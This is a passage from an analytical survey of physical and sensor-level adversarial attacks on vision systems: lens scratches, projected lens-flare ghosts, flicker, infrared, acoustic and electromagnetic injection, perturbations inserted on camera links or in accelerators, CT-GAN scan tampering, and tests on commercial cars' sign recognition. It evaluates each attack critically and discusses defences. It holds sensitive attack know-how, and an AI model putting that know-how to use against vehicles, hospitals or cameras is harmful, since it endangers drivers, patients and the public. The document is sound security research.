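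In a control test with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the night-time estimates by only +0.1% for one model and −1.6% for the other, so the effect depended on the lights. In a second control test, with clean covers on both cameras, the night-time estimates still differed by an average of 3.3% or 5.7%, depending on the model. The night-time shifts were much larger than these differences, but their exact size is uncertain.

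The attacker's control over the error depended on knowing the model. In daytime tests on one detector, scratches designed to make the car seem closer or farther away had the intended effect. But when the researchers took scratches designed for distance-estimation models and simulated them on detectors, the estimated distances barely changed. Instead, the detectors missed 13% to 52% of the vehicles, which is dangerous but not the error the attacker planned.

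Software defenses offered little protection. At night, two programs that remove lens flare reduced one shift from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They did better by day, when 30% to 45% of the shift remained, but they raised processing time from about 15 milliseconds per frame to 50 and 170, too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second. One also removed real headlights from the picture. Retraining a model on images with simulated scratches barely helped once the attacker designed new scratches for the retrained model.

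Adding a second camera does not necessarily prevent the error. The researchers put scratched glass over one lens of a commercial stereo camera, which calculates distance by comparing the views from two lenses. A surface 21 metres away then appeared to be about 2 metres away. The camera combines the two views into one estimate, so a fault in either can make the estimate wrong. An independent distance measurement from radar or lidar could expose the error, but the study did not test this. It also did not test cameras mounted behind a windscreen, where the glass is farther from the lens and the streak may look different.

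### Lens flare and exposure control

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a camera's lens without touching the camera. When bright light enters the lens, some of it bounces between the glass surfaces and leaves faint shapes called ghosts elsewhere in the picture. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) found that if the light comes from a projector, the ghost can contain a small version of the projected image. An attacker can use this to add a sign that isn't there or overlay a real one.

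Pointing a projector at the camera from directly in front of the sign would block the view of the sign. A ghost avoids this problem because it appears away from its source. If $O$ is the centre of the picture and $A$ is the position of the light source, the ghost appears at

$$G = O - \frac{A - O}{r},$$

where $r$ is a constant for that particular ghost. The source can therefore be off to one side, or even outside the picture, while the ghost lands on the sign.

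Automatic exposure helps the attacker. A camera that receives more light darkens the whole picture, and Man and colleagues found that this dims the real scene more than the ghost. They modelled the scene's brightness as multiplied by

$$\gamma = \frac{I_{\text{env}}}{I + I_{\text{env}}},$$

where $I_{\text{env}}$ is the surrounding light and $I$ is the light from the projector. When the two are equal, the real sign appears half as bright as before.

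Man and colleagues considered two attackers. Both can study a camera of the same type as the victim's, but only one knows the classifier. The other projects a reduced picture of the sign they want the classifier to report. The table shows how often this simpler attack made a classifier for eight US road signs report the chosen sign in indoor tests.

| Distance from projector to camera | Adding a sign | Altering a real sign |
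| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 10% | 0% |

When the researchers added the same reduced pictures to image files digitally, the success rates were 98% and 95% at the resolution available at 1 metre, but only 14% and 13% at the 5-metre resolution. At 1 metre, therefore, most of the loss came from distortion by the projector and camera. At 5 metres the main problem was resolution, because the ghost had room for a pattern of only 2 by 2 points, compared with 32 by 32 at 1 metre.

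An attacker who knows the classifier can compute a better pattern for the few points available. The calculation accounts for the camera's colour distortion and exposure control, and for the projector being able only to add light. This greatly improved the indoor results. Outdoors, with the projector about 4 metres from a camera on a car's bonnet, the attack changed signs to the chosen label in 51% of trials at dusk, 42.9% at night and none at noon. Success varied widely between signs, and changing "stop" to "yield" worked every time at dusk and at night.

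These results show that an attacker can control the label under favourable conditions. Man and colleagues cropped the image to the area containing the ghost before classifying it, much as Eykholt's group had done with its stop signs. They also assumed that an attacker could track a moving camera and keep the ghost over the sign. The attack also depends on the lens. On a second camera, for which they had not recalculated the optical model, it succeeded in adding signs 75% of the time at 1 metre and 12.5% of the time at 4 metres.

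A lens hood would block some light from the side, but Man and colleagues argued that it narrows the view too much for many vehicles and security cameras. They were also working on software to detect malicious ghosts. They expected false alarms, because natural ghosts are common and vary widely, and they warned that an attacker could design ghosts to evade the detector.

### Flickering light, infrared and sound

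Many camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which records a picture one row after another. A lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice may be on for some rows and off for others, which leaves light and dark stripes in the picture. The attacker needs to know the timing of the rows and how long each one collects light. To keep the stripes in the same place from frame to frame, the attacker must also synchronise the lamp with the camera.

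An attacker who can choose the pattern of these stripes can do more than spoil the picture. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) describes an earlier flickering-light attack that used full knowledge of the model and reached a success rate of up to 99%. The stripes appear because the sensor exposes its rows at different times. If a sensor exposes all its rows at once, the flicker can only brighten or darken the whole picture. Bright daylight should also weaken the stripes, since the lamp then contributes a smaller share of the light.

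Infrared attacks work because image sensors respond to some infrared light that the eye cannot see. A laser reflected off a traffic sign can create a bright patch in the picture while the sign looks normal to a driver. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* lists a 2024 attack of this kind. The attacker must know whether the camera has an infrared filter and have a clear line of sight to the sign. Such a filter is a direct remedy because it blocks the light before it reaches the sensor, but it is unsuitable for cameras that use infrared at night and does not stop attacks that use projectors or visible flicker.

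Sound can interfere with cameras that stabilise their pictures by measuring their own movement and shifting an optical part to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the motion sensor register movement that did not happen, so the compensation blurs the picture. The attacker needs to know which pitch affects the motion sensor but does not need to know the model's internals. Fitzsimmons and Czajka give a success rate of up to 46.2% for an acoustic attack.

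The figures of 99% and 46.2% do not show that light is more effective than sound, because they are best cases from different experiments and Fitzsimmons and Czajka do not explain how either study defined success. The physical mechanisms are more informative than the figures. The stripes produced by light let an attacker change some rows and not others, whereas the false movement produced by sound blurs most of the picture in the same direction. A car could detect the false movement by comparing the camera's motion sensor with one mounted elsewhere, provided that the sound does not affect both in the same way.

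### Electromagnetic interference

Cables inside a camera system can act as aerials. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines an attack on the cable that carries the picture from the sensor to the processor. Interference changes some of the bits in transit. The receiving electronics detect the error with a checksum, a number used to verify the data, and discard the damaged row. The next rows then move up to fill the gap.

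Each point on a camera's sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, in a pattern that alternates from row to row. When a row disappears, the software applies the wrong colours to the rows that follow, which produces coloured strips. The attacker does not need to know the model or the exact timing of the frames, but does need to find a signal that affects the cable, for example by testing an identical device. In this experiment, the transmitter was also within a few centimetres of the cable.

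Zhang and colleagues photographed a road from a bridge and collected 94 pairs of images, one normal and one disturbed in each pair. They tested three object detectors, first as supplied and then after fine-tuning them on the normal images. The scores in the table are mean average precision, which accounts for missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes.

| Detector | As supplied, normal | As supplied, disturbed | Fine-tuned, normal | Fine-tuned, disturbed |
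| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.0% | 10.9% | 67.6% | 50.5% |
| YOLOv8 | 26.9% | 21.0% | 68.0% | 31.1% |
| Co-DETR | 31.6% | 26.8% | 90.3% | 88.4% |

Zhang and colleagues took Co-DETR's small loss after fine-tuning as a sign that its transformer design, which relates distant parts of a picture to one another, makes it more robust. However, all three detectors lost about 5 or 6 percentage points before fine-tuning. They differed widely only after training on the normal picture from each pair. The detectors may have learned those particular scenes, which would inflate their scores on the normal pictures and make the size of the drop hard to interpret.

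The experiment shows that the attack can disrupt object detection. The fine-tuned YOLOv8 reported 34 trucks that were not there, apparently because it mistook coloured strips for parts of trucks. Zhang and colleagues counted missed and falsely detected objects after the attack, but did not try to cause a particular false detection. An attacker who wanted a false truck at a given place would need much more precise interference.

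Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested a complete phone without opening or modifying it. They placed a coil close to the phone to disturb the sensor's timing, which added moving vertical lines to the picture. The phone filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, and seven face-recognition programs compared the resulting images. The table gives the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons in which a program failed to recognise two images of the same person. The programs used a strict threshold, at which only 0.1% of comparisons between different people would match.

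| Program | Without interference | With interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-based matcher | 0.7% | 100% |
| VeriLook (commercial) | 0% | 22% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| InsightFace buffalo_l | 0% | 0% |
| InsightFace antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 100% therefore applies to one of the seven programs, which was built on a general-purpose image model. The commercial product's 22% failure rate is more relevant to real systems and is still serious. For GhostFaceNet, SFace and VGG-Face, the increase of about 2 percentage points is small compared with standard deviations of around 20. The comparisons also used frames from the same short video, whereas a phone normally compares a new picture with one stored earlier.

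Fitzsimmons and Czajka recommend ArcFace, a training method that separates the representations of different faces more sharply, as the best defence. Both programs that resisted the attack completely used it. GhostFaceNet also used it but had a higher error rate under interference, which they attribute to its much smaller size. Because only three programs used ArcFace, the test cannot separate its effect from that of size or training data.

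The paper also reports that interference made one program, VGG-Face, mistake people for somebody else. At the loosest threshold, it accepted 96% of the attacked faces as another person. But this threshold allows 5% of comparisons between different people to match even without an attack. If a face is compared with 49 others and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is $1 - 0.95^{49}$, or about 92%. The paper gives no equivalent rate for the clean images, so the 96% is weak evidence of impersonation. At the strictest threshold, the program accepted 14% of the attacked faces as another person, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

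Conductive shielding around a sensor and its cables reduces the interference that reaches them. The phone's ordinary casing did not block enough interference at close range, but the experiment did not test a phone with added shielding. To counter the attack on the cable, the processor could also reject frames with lost rows, which its checksum already detects, rather than close the gap and pass on false colours. The attacker could still interrupt the video, but would find it harder to cause false detections of trucks.

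Electromagnetic attacks may do more than cause disruption. Fitzsimmons and Czajka describe a 2025 study in which targeted and untargeted attacks on CCDs, a different type of image sensor from the one in the phone, had success rates of up to 99%. They also note that another group tested CCDs without housings, which lets interference in more easily. Results from exposed sensors may therefore overstate the same signal's effect on a finished product.

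### How lidar and microphones differ

Lidar measures distance by timing the return of the laser pulses it sends out. An attacker who sends a pulse back at the right moment can make the sensor report a point where there is nothing, and the timing determines how far away the point appears. This controls distance more directly than a streak on a lens does. The attacker still has to hit the sensor and create enough points, suitably arranged, for the software to recognise an object. Man and colleagues mention a lidar attack that assumes detailed knowledge of the sensor and the ability to track a moving target.

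Microphones give an attacker more control than cameras do, and with a simpler signal. Ultrasound or a laser beam of varying brightness can make some microphones register a spoken command that nobody has said. A single beam can carry a whole sentence because a microphone produces one stream of values over time, whereas one flickering lamp cannot separately set the millions of values in a camera's picture. Speech recognition also tolerates distortion, as Giechaskiel's phone test showed.

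The physical defences also differ. An opaque cover that lets sound through can protect a microphone from laser light, but a camera needs light to work. Filtering out ultrasound helps only before the electronics turn it into an audible signal. Varying the timing of lidar pulses makes it harder for an attacker to predict when a false return should arrive, but one who can detect each pulse and respond quickly may still succeed.

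### Comparing different sensors

Checking a camera against lidar or radar is most useful when both measure the same thing. If a scratched lens makes a car seem 6 metres farther away, radar can show that the estimate is wrong. If a projector changes the camera's reading of a sign from "stop" to "yield", lidar may detect a flat object beside the road but usually cannot show what is on it. An up-to-date map that records the sign would be a better check.

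Some attacks affect more than one sensor. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* cites a 2021 attack that used 3D-printed objects against systems combining cameras and lidar. It also describes DoubleStar, which shines two bright lights at a stereo camera to create a false distance reading. Comparing sensors works best if they respond to different physical signals.

The system also needs a safe response when its sensors disagree. If a car ignores the camera, it may miss a sign that only the camera can read. If it brakes at every disagreement, an attacker can stop it by disrupting one sensor, without controlling the model's output.

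## Studies that break into the link between sensor and model

Attacks that use stickers, scratched lenses or projectors do not need write access. A smaller group of studies gains write access by breaking into the path between the sensor and the model. Researchers disagreed early on about whether this was realistic. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Perception Deception* (2018) mentions "an ongoing debate" about tampering with a camera's video stream, and the speakers chose to alter objects instead because they considered that more practical.

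How realistic it is to assume access to the link between sensor and model depends on what the attacker has to do to get it. Khalid and colleagues list four parties who handle a machine-learning system during its life: the cloud platform that trains it, the supplier of the model, the manufacturer and the user. Any one or more of them could be untrustworthy, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ threat models. Attackers outside these four parties have to visit the equipment, infect it with malware or reach it over a network.

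Attacking over the network can take very little effort. *Spying on the Spy* (2023) examines hidden consumer cameras that all shipped with the same default password, and reports that an attacker could be anywhere on the Internet. In *PETIoT* (2023), researchers extracted video from a consumer camera's intercepted traffic, but could no longer do so after they added encryption. Watching a camera's video requires only read access, which does not let an attacker alter the video.

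### Intercepting a camera's data

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small device between a USB camera and the computer running an object detector. The device adds the same universal perturbation to every frame and sends the result to the computer as if it were the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to break into the computer's operating system.

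Wu and colleagues designed the pattern for YOLO, with full knowledge of the model. A detector of this kind proposes thousands of boxes. Each has a confidence value $c_i$ for containing an object and a set of label scores $p_i$. One version of the method adjusts the pattern to increase

$$\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i),$$

where $\sigma$ converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. Increasing the sum makes the detector report objects that aren't there, and decreasing it makes real objects disappear. The steps shrink as the search goes on, which stops the false boxes from jumping around between iterations.

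The researchers tested the false-object attack on videos from a driving simulator. On the map they had used to design the attack, the detector reported an average of 346 objects. On six other maps, which differed in surroundings, weather and time of day, the averages ranged from 25 to 100. A pattern from an earlier method produced fewer than four objects on every map.

These figures come from simulator recordings. The paper demonstrates the hardware but gives no success rate for it, so the effect of the full chain from camera to detector is unknown. Wu and colleagues point out that systems often resize pictures before detection, which could weaken the pattern. They also timed a version that computes a new perturbation for each frame. It processed 12.4 frames a second, which is enough for their recordings at 10 frames a second but too slow for a camera that records 30. That test used a desktop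 graphics card, which is much more powerful than anything an attacker could easily hide on a cable.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their attack needs no assumption about access to the detection system. The attacker doesn't need access to the operating system, but still has to reach the cable and know the model's parameters. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* classes the attack as white-box and digital, which seems right.

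Physical access to the link doesn't always give an attacker full write access. In *A practical man-in-the-middle attack on deep learning edge device*, Liu, He and colleagues (2023) inserted strips of light into the data from a different type of camera connection. According to Wu and colleagues, this attack needs no knowledge of the classifier's internals, but its hardware can insert only single-colour strips.

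A compromised manufacturer could build the perturbation into its cameras, which would remove the need for a visit. Wu and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not try it. The cameras would have to pass the buyer's tests, and the manufacturer would need to know or guess which model the buyer planned to use.

### Adding the perturbation inside the processor

Some defences inspect pictures as they arrive from the camera. In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) therefore assume that the camera is secure and add the perturbation inside the AI accelerator, a chip that runs the network's calculations.

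The attack relies on a simple property of the first layer in most image-recognition networks. This layer convolves the picture with a set of small filters, meaning that it slides each filter across the picture and takes weighted sums. For a filter $h$, a picture $x$ and a universal perturbation $u$,

$$h * (x + u) = h * x + h * u.$$

The accelerator can therefore process the picture and the pattern side by side and combine the results. The rest of the network then behaves as if the camera had delivered $x + u$, although no step adds the pattern to the picture itself.

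This doubles the number of multiplications in the first layer. Sadi and colleagues argue that nobody would notice, because modern accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so the workload already varies between pictures. This is plausible, but they did not test it against software that monitors the workload.

A single pattern applied to 50,000 ImageNet pictures changed between 84.2% and 90.8% of the labels across four networks. Random noise of the same strength had little effect on accuracy. These rates are higher than those Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured when they moved a universal perturbation to a different network. Their limit on the change was slightly tighter, at about 4% of the pixel range compared with 5% here, which may explain part of the difference.

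The evidence on access is much thinner. The researchers calculated the success rates in ordinary software, then demonstrated the modified calculation on a simulated chip, where they used full administrator rights to alter the program. They treated how malware would obtain those rights as outside the paper's scope, but cited earlier malware to argue that it could. Their attacker needs to know only the model's general task, not its parameters, but administrator rights over the machine are a strong assumption.

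### A test in a working hospital

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested access to the sensor pipeline in a hospital, where an attacker might have a real motive to seek it. A CT scanner takes X-ray images of the body in slices and sends them over the hospital's network to a central archive, from which radiologists retrieve them. An attacker who alters a scan in transit can therefore change the diagnosis.

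With the hospital's permission, the researchers got into the scanner's room at night and hid a small device on the connection between the scanner and the archive. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

The researchers scanned a medical dummy to avoid using a patient's data. The hospital's system sent the scan twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but the device could read both. Within ten minutes, the researchers had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

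The test showed that a short visit was enough to read a real scanner's output on a live hospital network. Mirsky and colleagues say they also manipulated scans there, but their account details only the interception. I see no strong reason to doubt that changes were possible, since the data was unencrypted and the device was in the middle of the connection.

The study covered only one hospital. The supplier of its archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice". The hospital's network therefore looks fairly typical for 2019, but this is little evidence of how easily a stranger could enter other scanner rooms. An attacker might not need to visit some targets, since the researchers also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 archive servers reachable from the Internet.

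| Study | Access the researchers demonstrated | Access they assumed | Knowledge of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Changing frames between their own camera and computer | Reaching the victim's cable unnoticed | All parameters |
| Sadi and colleagues | Changing the program on a simulated chip | Installing malware or a malicious component | General task only |
| Mirsky and colleagues | Reading scans on a live hospital network | Similar weaknesses at other hospitals | None |

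### How radiologists and software read the altered scans

The results on diagnosis come from a separate experiment with a public collection of lung scans. Mirsky and colleagues wrote software that cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre, and uses a neural network to fill the gap with a tumour or with healthy tissue that matches the surroundings. They trained the network on the public scans, without using the diagnostic software they later tried to deceive.

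Three radiologists each read 80 scans, 60 of them altered, without knowing about the tampering. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases with an added tumour and found none in 94% of cases where the software had removed the tumours. On the 20 unaltered scans they made one mistake between them. An award-winning screening program also reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. It still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans with tumours removed, according to the researchers' results table, although their text says it misdiagnosed every altered scan.

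After learning about the attack, the radiologists read 20 more scans and still misdiagnosed 60% of the cases with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. Each figure is based on only 15 readings, so neither is precise.

None of this depends on how the attacker gets in. The altered scan shows a tumour, so even a perfect model would report one, whereas a perfect model would not mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

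### Whether full access makes a perturbation unnecessary

An attacker who can rewrite the data has little obvious need to make the change subtle. The attacker in the accelerator study has administrator rights and could overwrite the network's output. An attacker with access to the camera cable cannot reach the output, but could replay recorded footage without knowing anything about the model, whereas the perturbation that Wu and colleagues designed requires all the model's parameters. Fraudsters who feed a prepared video to an identity check also replace the whole picture.

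I think the objection holds for a system that nobody watches and that has no second source of information. A study that grants full write access but allows only invisible changes measures how fragile the model is, and is much weaker evidence of what an intruder would do.

The objection is weaker when people look at the data. A radiologist reads both the scan and any software report, so changing only the report would leave it contradicting the scan. Mirsky and colleagues tested whether a crude change to the scan would fool a radiologist. They automatically pasted real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans, mixed these with ten genuine cancer scans, and asked one of the radiologists to find the fakes. The radiologist caught all ten, because the pasted tumours had the wrong texture or cut across nearby airways, but also called three genuine scans fake.

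Mirsky and colleagues contrast the pasted tumours with their own method, which they say works nearly every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the radiologist who saw the pasted tumours knew that some scans were fake. A fairer one is with the trial of their method in which radiologists had also been told about the fakes, where 60% of the added tumours still led to a misdiagnosis. The realistic method still has a large advantage, but nobody tested whether an unsuspecting radiologist would have noticed the pasted tumours.

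An attacker may also want an accident to look like an ordinary error. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes malware that waits inside a vehicle for a dangerous moment, then makes minimal changes to one camera's pixels so that the car misjudges where another vehicle or a pedestrian is going. For pedestrians, it needs to alter only 14 consecutive frames, about half a second at 30 frames a second. Somebody reviewing the video might see nothing wrong, whereas a replay of an empty road would contradict the car's other sensors and any witnesses.

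This only works if the detector's output is inconspicuous too. A sudden jump to 346 detected objects reveals the attack, even if the image looks normal.

Limited equipment is another reason to use a perturbation. Storing one pattern and adding it to every frame takes little memory or computing power. Producing a false video that follows the car's movements takes far more, and a device on a cable may not have enough.

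### What signed links and attestation can check

Link authentication lets a receiver detect changes made between two points. In the simplest arrangement, the sensor and the receiving computer share a secret key $k$. For frame number $i$ with contents $x_i$, the sensor calculates a short tag,

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(i, x_i),$$

and sends it with the frame. MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation whose result nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the tags differ. An attacker on the cable cannot produce a valid tag for $x_i + \delta$, and the frame number exposes a replay. The attacker can still cut the connection, but the receiver will notice.

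Some existing standards include ways to authenticate sensor data. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group whose camera interface is common in phones and cars, has specifications for authenticating image sensors and protecting the integrity of their data. DICOM, the standard format for medical scans, supports digital signatures, which the scanner creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

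Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect their attack was to have the scanner digitally sign its scans. Some suppliers already offered signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital archive that used them. They warned that signatures help only if the radiologist's viewing program checks them.

Link authentication does not protect against tampering after the check, which is when the attack on the accelerator takes place. Device attestation addresses that part of the path. The Internet Engineering Task Force set out a general architecture for it in RFC 9334 (2023). A device calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, signs the fingerprint with a protected key and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with the expected value.

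Sadi and colleagues argue that a protected area of the processor would not stop their attack, because the attacker alters the code and data before they enter it. Attestation could detect this if the fingerprint covers the altered code and somebody compares it with the fingerprint of a clean copy. It would not detect changes made after the fingerprint is taken, nor would it detect a malicious circuit in the chip, since the software would be genuine.

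Neither link authentication nor attestation can detect whether someone has manipulated the scene. In the earlier equation for the model's input, link authentication protects against $\delta$ on the protected part of the link, but not against changes to the scene $s$ or the lens $\ell$, or against the injected signal $a$. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera correctly records $c(\ell(s', v), n)$ and gives it a valid tag, and attestation correctly confirms that the camera is running the right software.

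Man and colleagues note that projecting light into a camera also bypasses cryptographic authentication, because it alters the data at its source. *CamPI* describes a newer attack that creates stripes in the picture by injecting signals through the camera's power supply. If the stripes are already in the data when the camera calculates the authentication tag, the tag will be valid.

A dishonest manufacturer could defeat both checks, because it installs the key and supplies the fingerprint that the verifier treats as correct.

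## Tests on commercial products

Signed links and attestation do not stop anyone from altering the scene, so it matters how finished products respond when someone does. In a laboratory, researchers choose the model and often decide which part of the picture it receives. A car from a dealer comes with its own camera, image processor and model, plus software that acts on the model's output, and the manufacturer discloses little about any of them. A tester can usually only put up a sign, drive past it and watch the dashboard.

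### Three published attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether known attacks could hide traffic signs from four cars of the 2023 and 2024 model years. They label the cars C1 to C4 without identifying them, but say that all four are among five named models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

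Wang and colleagues picked three attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. One came from Eykholt's group, and the others were SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the groups had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the research models from the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published figures of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the cars.

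The researchers designed each attack on two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, producing six altered versions of a stop sign and six of a 25 mph sign. They drove each car three times past every version of the signs it could recognise, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

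| Car | Sign | Altered versions that hid the sign | Car remembers a sign for 60 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two, the attack from Eykholt's group designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, worked against C2's stop sign recognition in all three runs.

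Results on research models were a poor guide to which attacks would work on commercial products. The two attacks that fooled C2 had transferred only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time in their original papers. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed car, but it failed to hide anything from any of the four products tested.

Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that works half the time will fail all three runs about one time in eight, so any single zero in the table could be bad luck, but bad luck could not explain all twenty-eight. Wang and colleagues say that more runs would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed, and that the earlier tests on cars had tried each attack only once.

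Their claim about coverage is harder to accept. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model each from only four. C2 also reacted quite differently from the other three cars, which is a reason to doubt that one model can represent a whole brand.

### Cars that remember a sign

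Hiding a sign is so hard probably because some cars keep it in memory until they have passed its position, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. In a separate experiment, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds.

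Because the car stores a sign once it has detected it, hiding attacks become harder and appearing attacks become easier. A hiding attack, which tries to keep the car from detecting a real sign, fails if the car detects the sign even once as it approaches. An appearing attack, which tries to make the car detect a sign that does not exist, needs only one false detection to succeed.

Suppose a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works 90% of the time at each one, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

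$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

whereas the chance of making a false sign appear at least once is

$$1 - 0.1^{10} \approx 0.9999999999.$$

If an attack that makes a false sign appear works only 10% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the car will still register the sign in $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of approaches. To hide a real sign in 90% of approaches, an attacker would need to succeed about 99% of the time at each moment.

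Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to convert results for single frames into an estimate for a whole approach. They divide the distance over which a detector normally sees the sign into $n$ equal segments and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack works in segment $i$. If the full distance is $d$, the car's speed is $v$ and the car needs a time $t$ to memorise a sign, it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The estimated success rates are

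$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs, filmed the signs outdoors from up to 30 metres, and ran research detectors on the recordings. The table compares the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign with the attack's estimated success over a whole approach to the sign at 25 to 35 mph.

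| Attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, frames | Six other detectors, whole approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eykholt's group | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The attack from Eykholt's group shows why an average success rate over frames can mislead. It hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that stores detections from earlier frames would almost certainly register the sign eventually.

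The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. The paper that introduced SIB proposed both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the known detector, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack when success was counted by frames. Over a whole approach, however, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. On unfamiliar detectors, they were 12.4% and 64.2%. A refinement meant to make false signs work at more distances raised success by 22 percentage points when counted by frames, but only from 98.2% to 100% over a whole approach.

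These estimates depend on the memorising time $t$ and on whether an attack's success at one moment is independent of its success at another, and nobody has measured either well. The experiment shows only that one second is enough to memorise a sign, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. If an attack tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding is easier than the formula implies. In the extreme case, the ten-moment example gives 90% for both kinds of attack. C2's results, which were either three successes out of three or none, look more like this than like ten independent chances.

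Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars either. C1 has no such memory, yet it resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled has one. The test may also have been strict on C1, since a brief appearance of the stop sign on the display could have counted as a failed attack. Still, C2's stop sign recognition and speed limit recognition both have the memory, so something else must distinguish them.

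The slow driving probably also made the attacks less likely to succeed. The tests began roughly 50 metres away, a distance a car covers in about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. With one chance per second and 90% success at each, the formula for hiding gives an overall success rate of about 10% at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The same signs may therefore succeed more often on a road than the overall rate of 6.67% in these tests.

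### Tests with higher success rates

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) were the first to report fooling a production car's sign recognition with printed adversarial signs. Their attack was meant to make the car read one speed limit as another, for example 50 km/h as 100. They designed the patterns on their own classifiers, using expectation over transformation, and limited the changes to shades of grey so that they would look like dirt or sun damage.

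The researchers expected fewer than 5% of such signs to work on an unfamiliar car, so they screened candidates before printing any. They displayed about 1,500 on a television, photographed the screen from different distances and angles, and ran a second classifier on the photographs. About 100 misled it in more than 90% of the positions from which it could read the ordinary sign. The researchers selected some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

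About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those worked on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h and in changing daylight. The researchers read the results from the car's internal network. They counted a sign as successful if the car reported the speed limit they wanted or if the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted the attack as a failure if the car ignored the sign, which would have been a success by Wang and colleagues' definition.

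The 40% is a share of preselected signs, so it gives little indication of how often an arbitrary pattern would work. However, an attacker could do the same screening and needs only one sign that works. Wang and colleagues tried six versions of each sign without first screening them on another model. This is a fair test of the published attacks, but it is less like what a patient attacker would do.

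Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) had much more success with false signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used a text-to-image generator to produce pictures that a detector identifies as traffic signs but most people do not. For instance, a picture might keep the general look of a speed limit sign but show a robot in place of the number. The method adjusts the generator's starting point until YOLO v5 detects the intended sign, and a second model checks that the picture still matches a description of the robot. An attacker could put the picture on a billboard, a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign.

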